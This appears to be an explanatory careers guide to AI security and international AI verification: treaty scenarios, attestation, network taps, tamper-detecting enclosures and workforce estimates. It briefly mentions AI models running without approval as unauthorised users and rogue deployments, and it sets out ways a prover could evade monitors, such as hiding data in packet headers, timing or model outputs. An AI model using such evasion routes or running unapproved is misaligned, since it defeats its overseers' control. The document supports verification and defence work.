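# Skills and careers in AI security and verification research, and why so few people do this work

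## What do AI security and AI verification researchers work on?

AI security means protecting AI models, and the hardware and software they run on, from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. AI verification means producing evidence about how a company or country trained its AI, or is using it, in a form that a distrustful outsider can check. Verification research on the most capable systems is very new. Baker, Kulp and colleagues knew of only a handful of papers on it from 2023 to 2025 when they wrote *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

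An AI model is stored as a file containing a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Developers find these numbers through training, which adjusts them slightly over and over and can occupy thousands of specialised processors for months. Anyone who copies the file has the model without needing to train it. The processors, called AI chips, are built for the bulk arithmetic that models need. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply power, cooling and network connections. Chips and servers also contain firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. An attacker who replaces the firmware may be able to make a machine misreport what it is doing.

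Security staff have to stop anyone from stealing or altering a model's weights. The thief may be a foreign intelligence service that breaks in over the network, or an employee with a valid password. Abbey Chaver, who surveyed the field for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from the classical definition of security as protecting information systems against unauthorised use. The survey also covers a newer worry, that the AI model itself might be the unauthorised user, running on its developer's computers in ways nobody approved.

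In verification, a prover makes a claim about its computing and a verifier checks it. The prover can be a company or a government, and the verifier can be a rival government or an international body. Verification is difficult because security staff must keep outsiders away from the weights, data and code that would settle most claims immediately.

Governments might want this because, as in arms control, a state may be willing to restrain itself only if it can check that its rival is doing the same. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification hardware and so has a commercial interest, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

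### Two states and a list of approved models

Suppose two rival states agree that certain data centres on each side will run only models from an approved list. In this example, State A is the prover and State B is the verifier, although under a real treaty each state would play both roles.

The example is hypothetical. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed a far more drastic agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous AI development. Verification is central to the proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Actual diplomacy has been less ambitious. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported in September that the two countries had agreed to continue their talks and had proposed a system for notifying each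 other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

State A's declaration can be short. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, suggests that for a rule this simple, it might be enough to state the fingerprint of each model and the identifiers of the hardware that will run it. A fingerprint is a short string computed from the weights file. Changing even one weight changes the string, and nobody can work out the weights from the string.

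To back up its short declaration, A has to keep the originals, meaning the weights and the records of what its machines did, and be ready to produce them, though not to B's officials. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two states would build, inspect and guard together. A would supply its records, B would supply its tests, and only the results would come out, in the simplest case a pass or a fail.

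B sees the declared fingerprints and hardware, a fingerprint of each record of work as A's data centre produces it, and the test results, but not the weights, the training data or anything A's users typed. Once A has handed over a record's fingerprint, it cannot change the record undetected, because the new version would not match. B can therefore pick records at random later and demand that A produce the originals inside the neutral facility.

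B does not need to check many of A's records. If a fraction $p$ of them is false and B checks $k$ at random, B finds at least one false record with probability $1-(1-p)^k$ (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give B a 96 per cent chance of finding one, whatever the size of the data centre. If only one in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. Sampling can therefore catch a large unapproved model that serves users all day, but it is likely to miss a single harmful exchange. Harack and colleagues warn that a small amount of use might be enough for something like designing a biological weapon.

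### What each side fears

A's officials fear that inspection is a cover for espionage. B might learn A's algorithms or steal the weights, and even a list of chip locations could help someone plan an attack. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and cite the precedent of Iraq, where Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his regime protected itself. A prover can therefore stall for reasons unrelated to the violation the inspectors are looking for.

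B's officials fear that A is lying, but they also have secrets to protect. If A's engineers learn which questions B uses to test a model, they can prepare a model that passes, so B's tests also go into the sealed facility.

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's problem into four parts, and in the example each part corresponds to a way for A to cheat:

- A declares an approved model and runs a different one.
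- A declares truthfully what it runs, but the model lacks approval or fails the agreed standard, and A hopes that B will not notice.
- A runs unapproved models on the declared machines and leaves that work out of its records.
- A runs them somewhere else, in a data centre that B has never heard of.

A sensible cheat picks whichever of these B watches least, so the arrangement is about as good as its weakest part. The hidden data centre would not technically break an agreement that covers only certain named sites, but it would make the agreement worthless. Finding it is more a job for intelligence agencies and people who track chip sales than for anyone inside the declared building.

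No single instrument covers the whole list. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device to catch undeclared work in a known data centre and to supply raw evidence for checking the declared work. They leave hidden sites and model approval to others. A trusted power meter covers less, because it cannot confirm that the declared computation ran. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) has to assume that it did.

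### Where the engineer, the cryptographer and the diplomat come in

The diplomat's work comes first because, before anyone can build a device, the two governments have to settle which data centres the agreement covers, who approves a model and by what test, and how sure B must be before it accepts that A is complying. They also have to agree where to put the neutral data centre, and whether to rely on software alone for the verdict or let human inspectors step in when the result is unclear.

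Some of these choices involve negotiation as well as engineering. A may want B to check its records only after a delay, to protect current operations. A longer delay would also give A more time to run a forbidden model before B found out. An engineer can work out how short the delay could be, but not how long a delay B should tolerate.

"Approved" is hard to define. A machine can check a rule such as "this model scored below a set mark on this test", but a model that passes may still pose the danger that the governments had in mind. Baker and colleagues treat turning governance goals into concrete, checkable claims as a separate unsolved problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has both Chinese and Western authors, takes up the same problem.

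Engineers are needed at the data centre to confirm that the chips and their firmware match what was declared, and that no unlisted cable leaves the room. Engineers also have to build the equipment that records what the machines do, either as features inside the chips (attestation) or as devices on the cables (network taps). According to Cankaya and colleagues, a network tap must prevent A from smuggling significant amounts of information past it and B from extracting A's secrets from it. It must also process millions of packets a second without noticeably slowing the data centre.

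The cryptographer works on the rules of the exchange. The fingerprints must bind A to its records without revealing them. B must choose its sample after A has committed to its records, because otherwise A could alter just the ones B was going to request. If the scheme needs random numbers, neither state can be allowed to pick them alone.

Estimates of how soon verification could work vary. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules on data-centre computing could not yet be verified, but could be after about five years of serious effort. They thought that devices outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states will be able to get round the technical methods until research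 has advanced a good deal. These estimates are compatible if a working device is easier to build than to secure against a hostile intelligence service, which seems the likeliest reading. That would also explain why the field wants people who break hardware as well as people who build it.

### Why the two fields want many of the same people

The neutral data centre in the example would hold the most valuable secrets of two rival states, making it an obvious target. Protecting it is AI security work. Harack and colleagues say that both of their technical designs depend on cutting-edge security, among other things. Flawed verification equipment would be worse than none, because the prover would have let a tool for spying into its own data centre.

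Chaver's shortlist of five neglected problems in securing AI infrastructure includes both "secure compute verification" and protecting model weights from theft. Chaver expects that someone who finds one of the five intractable could move to another fairly easily, because the techniques overlap so much. This is a funder's judgement from what Chaver calls a shallow investigation, and Chaver cites no record of people who have made such a move, but the two-state example gives it some support.

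Verification differs from ordinary security work in that the owner of the machines, who would normally want the protection to succeed, may be the attacker, with physical access and as much time as it likes. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, the prover controls the machine's workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states, while the verifier has a reading from a power meter. Experience of protecting a device that is already in an opponent's hands is therefore worth more here than experience of guarding a company's network. Some roles also belong to only one field. A treaty negotiator has little to do in a company's security team, and the staff who monitor that company's employee accounts for signs of intrusion have no direct counterpart in verification.

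### What the words mean in job advertisements

AI verification can involve finding out what a foreign data centre is running, but job listings for a "verification engineer" are mostly for other work. In the chip industry, verification means checking that a circuit design meets its specification before a factory makes it, while mistakes are still cheap to fix. In software, verification, especially "formal verification", means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, with a computer checking the proof.

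The skills do carry over, which adds to the confusion. Chaver lists formal verification experts among the people AI security could use. Chip checking becomes relevant when B asks whether a device A supplied contains a hidden circuit. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of checks for such circuits at the design and manufacturing stages, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

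"AI security" also has several meanings. Many advertisements use it for defending ordinary computer systems, such as those of banks or power grids, against attackers who use AI. Chaver counts that as a separate category, and finds it much better funded and better known than protecting the models themselves. People in government and policy also now say "AI security" where they used to say "AI safety", and in that sense the term can cover almost any harm AI might do.

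From here on, "AI security" means protecting AI models and the machines they run on, and "AI verification" means checking claims about how someone trained or uses AI. The mathematical kind of verification is always called "formal verification", and the chip industry's kind is called "chip design verification".

The work involves many trades, even within those narrower meanings. In a 2026 call for recruits to AI verification, Naci Cankaya asked for engineers who work with FPGAs (chips whose circuits can be configured after manufacture), data-centre networks, silicon photonics, analogue and mixed-signal circuits, or machine-learning systems. Cankaya also wanted cryptographers, formal verification researchers, cybersecurity and hardware security specialists, builders of high-frequency trading hardware, and independent hackers. The non-engineering roles included founders, salespeople, investors,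 technology policy researchers, arms-control veterans, diplomats, people who know the Chinese AI scene, funders, fundraisers and programme managers.

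## How many people do this work full time?

Very few people seem to work on these problems full time. In a post on 8 January 2026, Chaver estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on five problems in securing AI infrastructure, and that their combined effort came to roughly 40 to 60 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Two people who each spend half their working week on a problem count as one FTE.

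Verification, one of the five problems, had 20 to 30 contributors. Chaver does not give a separate FTE figure for it, but contributors across all five problems spent an average of between a third and a half of their working time on this work. If that also held for verification, its contributors would make up roughly 7 to 15 FTEs. The true figure could be higher, because a firm like Amodo employs engineers to build verification hardware.

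### Where the figure of 120 comes from

Chaver listed the organisations working on each problem, then estimated how many people at each had contributed to relevant projects. The survey leaves out research that relies heavily on machine learning, such as attempts to train models to behave well. These are the results for the five problems:

| Problem | Examples of the work | Estimated contributors |
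|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights and algorithms | Putting Security Level 5 into practice; regulations on security standards | 30–40 |
| Tampering with models | Filtering training data and tracing its origin; planning for sabotage during development | 30–50 |
| Misuse by unauthorised people | Identity checks on customers; safety features on chips | 2–10 |
| Secure compute verification | Checking training and other AI work in data centres; protecting the checking tools from tampering | 20–30 |
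| Using AI workers that may be untrustworthy | Detailed permissions for AI workers; monitoring them inside the company | 5–15 |
| Rogue deployments (AI running without its developer's approval) | Watching network boundaries and computer use; plans for responding | 1–5 |
| **Sum of the rows** | | **88–150** |

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of RAND's five levels of model protection and is meant to withstand the most capable states. The table has six rows for five problems because Chaver's shortlist combines theft and tampering into one problem. *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, a companion guide to the shortlist, has a separate heading for each of the six.

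Chaver presumably got "about 120" from the midpoint of the summed range, which is 119. The figure must include the tampering row, because the range without it would be 58 to 100. The first row is more relevant to readers who think of AI security mainly as protecting weights from theft. Chaver found only 30 to 40 people in that row, and they are not all engineers, since some work on regulation.

Adding up the rows double-counts anyone who worked on two of the problems, which may be common because the techniques overlap so much. RAND, for example, has published research on both securing model weights and verifying international agreements. Chaver also counted people who "have worked" on the problems, which could include some who have since moved on. The number of people active at any one time was therefore probably below 120, before allowing for anyone Chaver missed.

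The FTE figure is weaker than the contributor figure. Chaver built the contributor figure from a list of organisations but does not show how 120 contributors became 40 to 60 FTEs, and warns that the table does not reflect how much time people commit. The range is best read as an informed guess. As a grantmaker, Chaver is likely to hear about projects that outsiders do not, but also wrote the post to persuade more people to work on these problems, and a low count helps that case. This is a reason to want a second count from someone who does not fund this work, but it is not evidence that the first one is wrong.

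### The problems that attract more people

Using the same method, Chaver found 150 to 200 people working to secure critical infrastructure, for example by rewriting its code in a safer programming language. Another 150 to 200 worked on what Chaver calls epistemic security, meaning ways of telling whether something is authentic, such as watermarks on AI-generated material and records of where digital evidence came from. Each group is larger than the shortlist's combined total and five to ten times the size of the verification group.

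Between 120 and 150 people contributed to securing AI-written code, and 70 to 80 worked on things like tests of AI hacking ability and decoys that lure AI agents. But some work outside the shortlist is thinly staffed. Chaver found only 5 to 10 people studying how to recognise and report real-world AI-enabled attacks.

One person estimated all these figures in the same way, so a general tendency to guess too low or too high would not change the comparison much. It would change if workers were easier to find for some problems than for others. The better-staffed problems involve public programmes and bodies, including the US defence research agency DARPA, the Department of Homeland Security and C2PA, an industry group that works on the provenance of digital media. A company's internal security team is much harder to see from outside, so some of the gap may come from where Chaver was able to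 look.

Many more than 200 people protect the world's power grids, water systems and hospitals, so for the critical infrastructure figure Chaver must have counted only those whose projects respond to advanced AI. The shortlist figures are also narrow, covering only people who significantly advanced the work with regard to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

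### Earlier and wider counts

An older estimate comes from *Expert in AI hardware*, a career guide from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. It estimated that, as of mid-2023, 10 to 20 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on compute governance, which means using control over AI chips and data centres to govern AI, and another 3 to 12 worked on forecasting AI progress with a focus on hardware. The estimates came from asking people in the field and adding up the known workers, with some allowance for uncertainty at the upper end. They include only people concerned with existential risk and exclude support staff.

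The 2023 estimate of 10 to 20 people and Chaver's estimate of 20 to 30 are compatible with rapid growth in verification or with hardly any, because they measure different things. The 2023 estimate is in full-time equivalents, while Chaver's counts contributors. The 2023 estimate also covers compute governance, which includes work such as mapping the chip supply chain and studying how to limit access to chips, most of which is not verification.

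The evidence suggests that the field was tiny in 2023. 80,000 Hours noted that some aspects of AI hardware had no expert among the people working on existential risk. Model security also started small. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team recalls that the team had two people in 2022, both part-time.

The usual reference for the wider field of AI safety is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Around 600 do technical research and 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese listed organisations, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn presence and published output, and then made what McAleese describes as an intuitive guess at the number of FTEs.

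Chaver's 40 to 60 FTEs are equal to 3.6 to 5.5 per cent of McAleese's 1,100. McAleese attributed 50 technical FTEs to the UK's AI Security Institute alone, which is the midpoint of Chaver's range for all five problems combined.

However, most of the people in Chaver's count may not be in McAleese's, so the percentage is not really a share. RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Amodo and the security startup Irregular all work on problems from Chaver's shortlist, but none of them appears in McAleese's tables. McAleese's "AI security" category contains only five organisations, with 21 FTEs between them. Chaver's survey lists one of the five, Palisade Research, under recognising attacks in the wild, which is not on the shortlist.

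If McAleese missed all of Chaver's people, adding them to the total lowers the range only slightly, to between 3.5 and 5.2 per cent. A larger correction might be needed for other people McAleese missed. One reader pointed out that McAleese's figures for past years rise with each revision, and suggested that the current count of technical researchers might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. McAleese agreed that adding more organisations had raised many of the estimates, but attributed part of the rise to a simpler model in which every organisation has always been its present size. If the reader is right, AI safety would have had 1,400 to 1,700 FTEs, and Chaver's group would be 2.4 to 4.3 per cent of them. Under all of these assumptions, the group's share is between about one in forty and one in eighteen, provided that Chaver's own figure is about right.

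### Who is missing

Security staff at AI companies are probably the largest group that is hard to count. Frontier companies, which develop the most capable models, need people to protect those models every day, and much of that work never becomes public. Whether these staff belong in the count depends partly on the definition. Someone who manages employee accounts at a frontier company helps keep the weights safe, but is probably not advancing the field in Chaver's sense.

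The definition of this work can affect the count more than anything else. IBM's security research team has over 200 researchers working on cybersecurity, AI security, cloud and systems security, information security and cryptography, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Leadership Team* page. Including all of them would nearly triple Chaver's figure of 120, but including only those trying to keep foreign intelligence services from obtaining a frontier model might add nobody.

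The same difficulty arises with academics. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* describes academic research on backdoors as popular, and the US intelligence community's research agency encourages it through its TrojAI project. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and can trigger later. Backdoors fall under tampering, where Chaver found only 30 to 50 people. That number seems too low for a popular academic subject, unless Chaver left out most researchers who do not have existential risk in mind.

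The same may be true of hardware. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, for instance, works on detecting tampering through the physical properties of AI hardware, which is useful for verification whatever the motive. Chaver's figures are much too low as a count of people with relevant knowledge, but they are a better guide to how many were applying it to these particular problems.

Nobody outside government can count the people doing classified work. States have obvious reasons to study how to protect models and find out what rivals are running in their data centres. Chaver acknowledges having probably missed non-public research and independent researchers. The number of people missed could be close to zero or larger than the whole public field.

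China is another gap. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, by Naci Cankaya, reports that participants at a verification workshop in Berkeley in spring 2026 concluded that mainland China had a small but emerging AI safety community and essentially no community working on verification for treaties. This was a view from outside China, and the paper by Shih, Song and colleagues has Chinese authors, so the number of people is at least not zero. McAleese includes some Chinese groups, such as Yaodong Yang's at Peking University with 10 FTEs, but lists that group under the safety of language models.

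Chinese companies also have staff who defend their systems, though their work on model security may be easier to miss. These companies may need fewer people to guard weights, because some leading models from outside the United States have publicly available weights, which don't need protection from theft.

### Why workshop attendance is a poor substitute

About 40 people spent two days at the Berkeley workshop planning verification methods for future international AI agreements. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, initiated the workshop. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on the assurance and verification of AI development (AViD) in San Francisco on 17 May 2026. The safety nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted it.

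Both figures are above Chaver's 20 to 30 contributors to verification, but they count workshop attendees, who don't necessarily have jobs in the field. The Berkeley participants came from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits, and some were independent researchers. Any of them could have spent two days on verification and then gone back to other work. AViD took place alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a major academic conference, so security researchers already in town could easily attend. Funders also attended, according to *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026).

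The increase from 40 to over 100 does not show that the field more than doubled in a few months either, because AViD was relevant to more people. The Berkeley meeting was about international agreements, while AViD also covered outside audits of AI companies and ways of proving to a customer which version of a model is running. The organisers ended their report with a list of grants, a hackathon and an incubator for people who wanted to found or join organisations. They would have had less reason to advertise these if most of the audience already worked on verification full time. Only three employers on the list were hiring people to build prototypes: Amodo, RAND and the startup Lucid Computing.

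Attendance is better evidence of how many people the field could draw on. About a hundred researchers and engineers spent a day there, which is encouraging for a subject that had perhaps 7 to 15 full-time equivalents a few months earlier.

### What has changed since January 2026

No newer head count seems to have replaced Chaver's. In August, Perrigo (2026) still described the people building verification technology as "a small group of engineers" in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. By then, Amodo was working on a pilot system to record the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia chips and rerun some of the work to check it. The firm also had separate projects on power measurement, network tap design and memory wiping, while Lucid Computing ran its own research. That much parallel work suggests that the field had grown, but not by how much. On 1 December, David (in Somerville)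 (2026) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools were not ready to deploy.

McAleese found that the number of FTEs in technical AI safety had been growing by about 21 per cent a year. At that rate, Chaver's 40 to 60 FTEs would have grown to roughly 48 to 71 by December 2026. Verification attracted new attention during the year and may well have grown faster. But even if the group had doubled, it would have had only 80 to 120 FTEs, well below the size of IBM's security research team.

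## What do hardware and firmware engineers do?

Hardware and firmware engineers build the equipment that produces evidence about what a data centre's machines are doing, and try to break it before an opponent does. AI chips already contain some of this equipment. Engineers have to add the rest to data centres that are already running, as devices on the network cables, sealed cases around servers and meters on the power supply.

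Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions inside hardware that serve a policy goal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes four kinds: reports on how a developer trained or used a model, evidence of how many chips are working together, evidence of where a chip is, and licences that a chip needs to work. The paper covers network cards and switches as well as AI chips, and notes that some mechanisms might need only new firmware. Engineers can update the firmware on machines already in service, whereas a redesigned chip takes years to arrive.

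### How a server reports which firmware it runs

In the example of the two rival states, B wants to know whether a server in A's data centre runs the declared firmware. B cannot simply ask the server, because altered firmware could give the right answer. Attestation gets round this by recording each piece of firmware before it has a chance to run. Designs differ in detail, but the usual sequence is this:

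1. When the power comes on, the chip runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in its circuits.
2. This program checks the manufacturer's signature on the first piece of firmware and refuses to continue if the signature is wrong. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. The program computes a hash of the firmware (the technical name for the fingerprints described earlier), adds it to a protected register, and only then starts the firmware.
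4. The firmware does the same for the next component, which does the same for the one after that, until the whole system is running. Engineers call this measured boot.
5. B sends a random number that it has never used before. The device signs the register's value together with this number, using a key that should never leave the chip.
6. B checks the signature and the random number, then compares the register's value with the one it expected.

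Each new component $c$ changes the register $r$ according to the formula

$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(c))$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. The register starts from a known value, and software can change it only through this formula.

Suppose A replaces the second component with an altered version. The first component is still genuine, so it hashes the altered one before starting it, and the register now holds the wrong value. The altered component then controls the machine and can add more hashes to the register, but to restore the value B expects, it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with a sound hash function. A could also send B a report from before the change, but it would contain the wrong random number.

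A matching value proves only that the machine loaded the firmware B expected. The value still matches if that firmware has a flaw, and it may still match if someone alters the firmware in memory after it has started. B also needs a correct list of expected values, which changes with every update, so somebody has to review each new version and confirm that the published code produces the hash on the list.

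### Who writes the firmware and who tests it

Firmware engineers write the chain of components that boot a computer, and sometimes the fixed program at its start, where a mistake is permanent. They also write the update system, which has to accept genuine repairs and refuse old versions with known flaws. The AI chip designer Graphcore advertised for a *Principal Security Firmware Engineer* to design trusted boot mechanisms and secure updates for its AI computers. Another job advertised under the same title required at least five to ten years in firmware or embedded systems (computers built into other devices) and strong skills in C and C++, the languages used for most firmware.

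Experience of using security mechanisms may not be enough. *Member of Technical Staff*, a listing for a security engineering post, asked for people who had themselves shaped a secure boot chain, a system of keys or an attestation process. The employer expected very few candidates to have every skill on its longer preferred list.

Hardware security researchers look for ways a finished chip departs from its design. They test whether it accepts firmware it should reject, whether a secret key can leak, and whether someone with physical access can make it behave incorrectly. One such job is Arm's *Staff Hardware Security Engineer* (2026). Many other firms' chips use Arm's processor designs. The engineer finds problems in the silicon's security features, demonstrates them, and works with the designers on improvements. Frontier companies want related skills. OpenAI, for example, has advertised for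 a *Hardware Platform Security Architect*.

Attestation is also the basis of confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted and isolated during use and can prove which code is handling it. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (2025), Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed extending these features from single chips to a whole data centre, with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check. Aarne argued that this needs precise standards as well as research, because governments cannot mandate or negotiate over a property nobody has specified.

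Confidential computing is not yet ready for that role. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current versions are typically impractical for running the largest models at scale, because the weights take up several terabytes of memory. They also give limited protection against a sophisticated attacker with physical access to the hardware, which any prover has.

### Why a rival state may not trust the chip maker's keys

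The signature in step 5 is only as trustworthy as the key that made it. The chip maker normally installs or certifies that key. Anyone who controls the maker's certifying key could produce a validly signed report for a machine that runs something else or does not exist.

This is awkward for an agreement between the United States and China. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few companies dominate the supply of AI chips, including Nvidia in design and TSMC in manufacturing, and that most are in countries allied with the United States. If China inspected an American data centre, the company vouching for the chips would be subject to American law. If the United States inspected a Chinese data centre full of American chips, Chinese officials might worry that the chips contained a backdoor for American intelligence. Either concern could arise without evidence that Nvidia had done anything wrong.

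One answer would be a chip that both states trust. Baker and colleagues say the engineering for this would include openly published designs for secure boot and confidential computing, and a way to scan a finished chip to check that its layout matches the published design. The makers of leading AI chips would then have to adopt the designs. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin for error of any technical method.

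*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) recommends that the field give mutually trusted processors very low priority. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can hide a malicious change in a chip without adding circuitry, and that even an electron microscope would struggle to detect it.

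The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different periods. An agreement that needed to start within months would have to work with the chips already in data centres. One that lasted for decades would outlive several generations of chips, so the case for building trustworthy features into later chips would be much stronger.

### Recording traffic without a shared chip

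Cankaya proposes instead that each state use its own chips, with the other able to check everything those chips send. The proposal is a working draft, published to invite corrections. State B would place network taps on the cables between state A's AI servers and the outside world, and the taps would send B only hashes of the traffic.

A now has B's electronics in its building, reading its most sensitive traffic, so A needs to know that only hashes are leaving. The draft relies on an optical splitter, a part that contains no logic and that inspectors can examine under a microscope. In one common type, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that some of the light goes each way. A splitter on the tap's output gives A a copy of every bit that B receives, and A can recompute the hashes from its own data to see whether they match.

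B's device might still send a hidden message in the colour or timing of its light. A therefore passes the hashes through a relay that turns the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends them on in batches or at random times. B has no reason to trust A's relay, so another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output for B to compare with what B sent. The tap doesn't timestamp its hashes, because the last digits of a precise timestamp could carry a message. Instead, each state records when a hash arrives.

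A might try to smuggle results past the tap. Network packets have headers, which hold addresses and other delivery information, and A could hide data in the header fields that can take almost any value. A could also encode data in the gaps between packets. An active warden is a device that overwrites the free fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Researchers at Rice University built one by reprogramming a network switch, but Cankaya reports that nobody has yet built one into the circuits of an FPGA. Cankaya considers this one of the open engineering problems in the draft that are most ready for someone to start on.

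Paper designs are still far from working equipment. Cankaya and colleagues tested their design in a simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They are confident that hardware will be fast enough because other groups have built the main components separately and run them at that speed.

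Engineers also have to decide what to hash. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* lists several options, from the entire packet to just its content, known as the payload. The choice matters because operators rarely keep old packet headers. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that even an honest operator cannot reproduce a hash that covers headers it has thrown away.

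The number of packets in each hash is another compromise. Cankaya and colleagues calculate, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that hashing every packet separately could produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year in a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. A single hash for a month's traffic would take almost no space, but B would have to rerun a month of work to check it.

Even with a perfect tap, A could hide information in the slight differences between an AI model's outputs for the same input. In the worst case, according to Cankaya and colleagues, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The remedy is to recompute the outputs more exactly, which is a job for machine-learning engineers.

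### Why the designs favour FPGAs and simple logic

Cankaya and colleagues favour FPGAs partly for security. Engineers configure these chips after manufacture, so an attacker in the supply chain cannot know in advance which circuit a chip will contain.

A programmable network card is easier to buy and program than an FPGA, and would often be fast enough. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 AI chips sends less than one gigabit a second to the outside world, so a cheap ten-gigabit card could monitor it. But such a card usually depends on its own software or its host computer's, which A could attack, while an FPGA can do the whole job in circuitry. A network card may be good enough for a first demonstration, but B would want something harder to attack before relying on it against another state.

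Some products combine the two. The German company Infodas sells a network card built around an FPGA, which staff configure in a secure facility after manufacture. The card is approved for information that Germany, the European Union and NATO classify as secret.

Cankaya wants the tap to read only the parts of a packet needed to find the payload, and never to interpret the payload. Code that interprets complicated data is a common source of security flaws, and a small fixed circuit is also more realistic to verify formally. Separate machines in a sealed environment can do the harder analysis later.

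The drawback of such a simple tap is that it does not detect where one file ends and the next begins, so it splits the traffic at arbitrary points when hashing it. A would have to supply a list showing which hashes belong to which piece of work, and the sealed environment would check it. Cankaya asks readers whether the tap could safely do a little more.

Financial markets have used similar equipment for years, which is why verification projects look for people who have built trading hardware. The German stock exchange installed 60 FPGA-based devices from Arista to copy and timestamp its network traffic, partly because European rules require precise trading records. The precedent is only partial, because an exchange chooses its own monitoring equipment and does not expect a foreign intelligence service to have tampered with it.

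Parts should be a minor expense. Cankaya estimated that tapping a data centre of 200,000 AI chips would take about 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers, costing $885,000, with allowance for 100 times the expected outside traffic. That is roughly 0.01 per cent of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Operators may worry more about reliability, because a failed tap could cut off a unit of 256 chips from its customers. Cankaya estimates that such a unit can earn about $100,000 a day.

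Taps on the much busier connections between AI chips would be harder to build. Cankaya estimates that they would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent as much as the data centre, and they could record only random samples. Splitters also weaken the light, and Amodo is testing whether enough would remain for the fastest links. Splitters do not work on copper cables, which connect chips over short distances. Tapping these cables would require help from equipment makers and at least a year of work before manufacturing could begin.

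### Cases that detect interference

A tap is of little use if A can open it and change its wiring, and attestation is of little use if A can reach the keys inside a chip. The startup TamperSec makes secure enclosures for AI hardware to prevent this kind of access. Many tamper-detecting enclosures surround the hardware with a mesh of very fine conducting tracks. A small circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone drills or cuts through it. The device can then raise an alarm or erase its keys.

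TamperSec divides the work between two kinds of engineer. Its electronic engineer designs the sensor layers, conducting tracks, shielding and circuit boards, then tests them under heat and electromagnetic interference. Its embedded systems engineer writes the firmware that takes the measurements and controls the response. Some of this work is materials engineering, because the layers must be hard to remove or repair without leaving a trace, and the case must let the server cool. TamperSec did not advertise for a materials specialist, but it listed basic mechanical design as a bonus.

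False alarms are a large part of the problem. Heat, vibration and ageing also change electrical readings, and owners would soon switch off a case that erased its keys whenever the weather was hot. Signal processing, the mathematics of extracting information from noisy measurements, helps to distinguish an attack from ordinary disturbance. In Technology Innovation Institute's *Senior Software Engineer* (2026), a post in the United Arab Emirates, the engineer writes firmware for a tamper-detection system and needs strong signal processing skills to recognise genuine intrusions.

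Cankaya doubts that any enclosure will soon fully protect against a highly capable state, and so assumes that guards, cameras and inspections will also protect the equipment. Baker and colleagues still list designing and manufacturing suitable server enclosures as an open problem.

Servers can leak information through radio signals or their power cables, so the room around them needs protection too. Governments have standards for shielded rooms, but Cankaya considers these standards unsuitable for rapid, large-scale use. For instance, some of the power filters are made in small batches and assembled and tested mostly by hand. Cankaya suggests that electrical engineers test cheaper defences, including jammers that drown out hidden signals while listening for them. The work uses ordinary parts such as antennas, vibration sensors and circuit boards, and an engineer could start without a background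 in AI.

### Measuring power and checking memory

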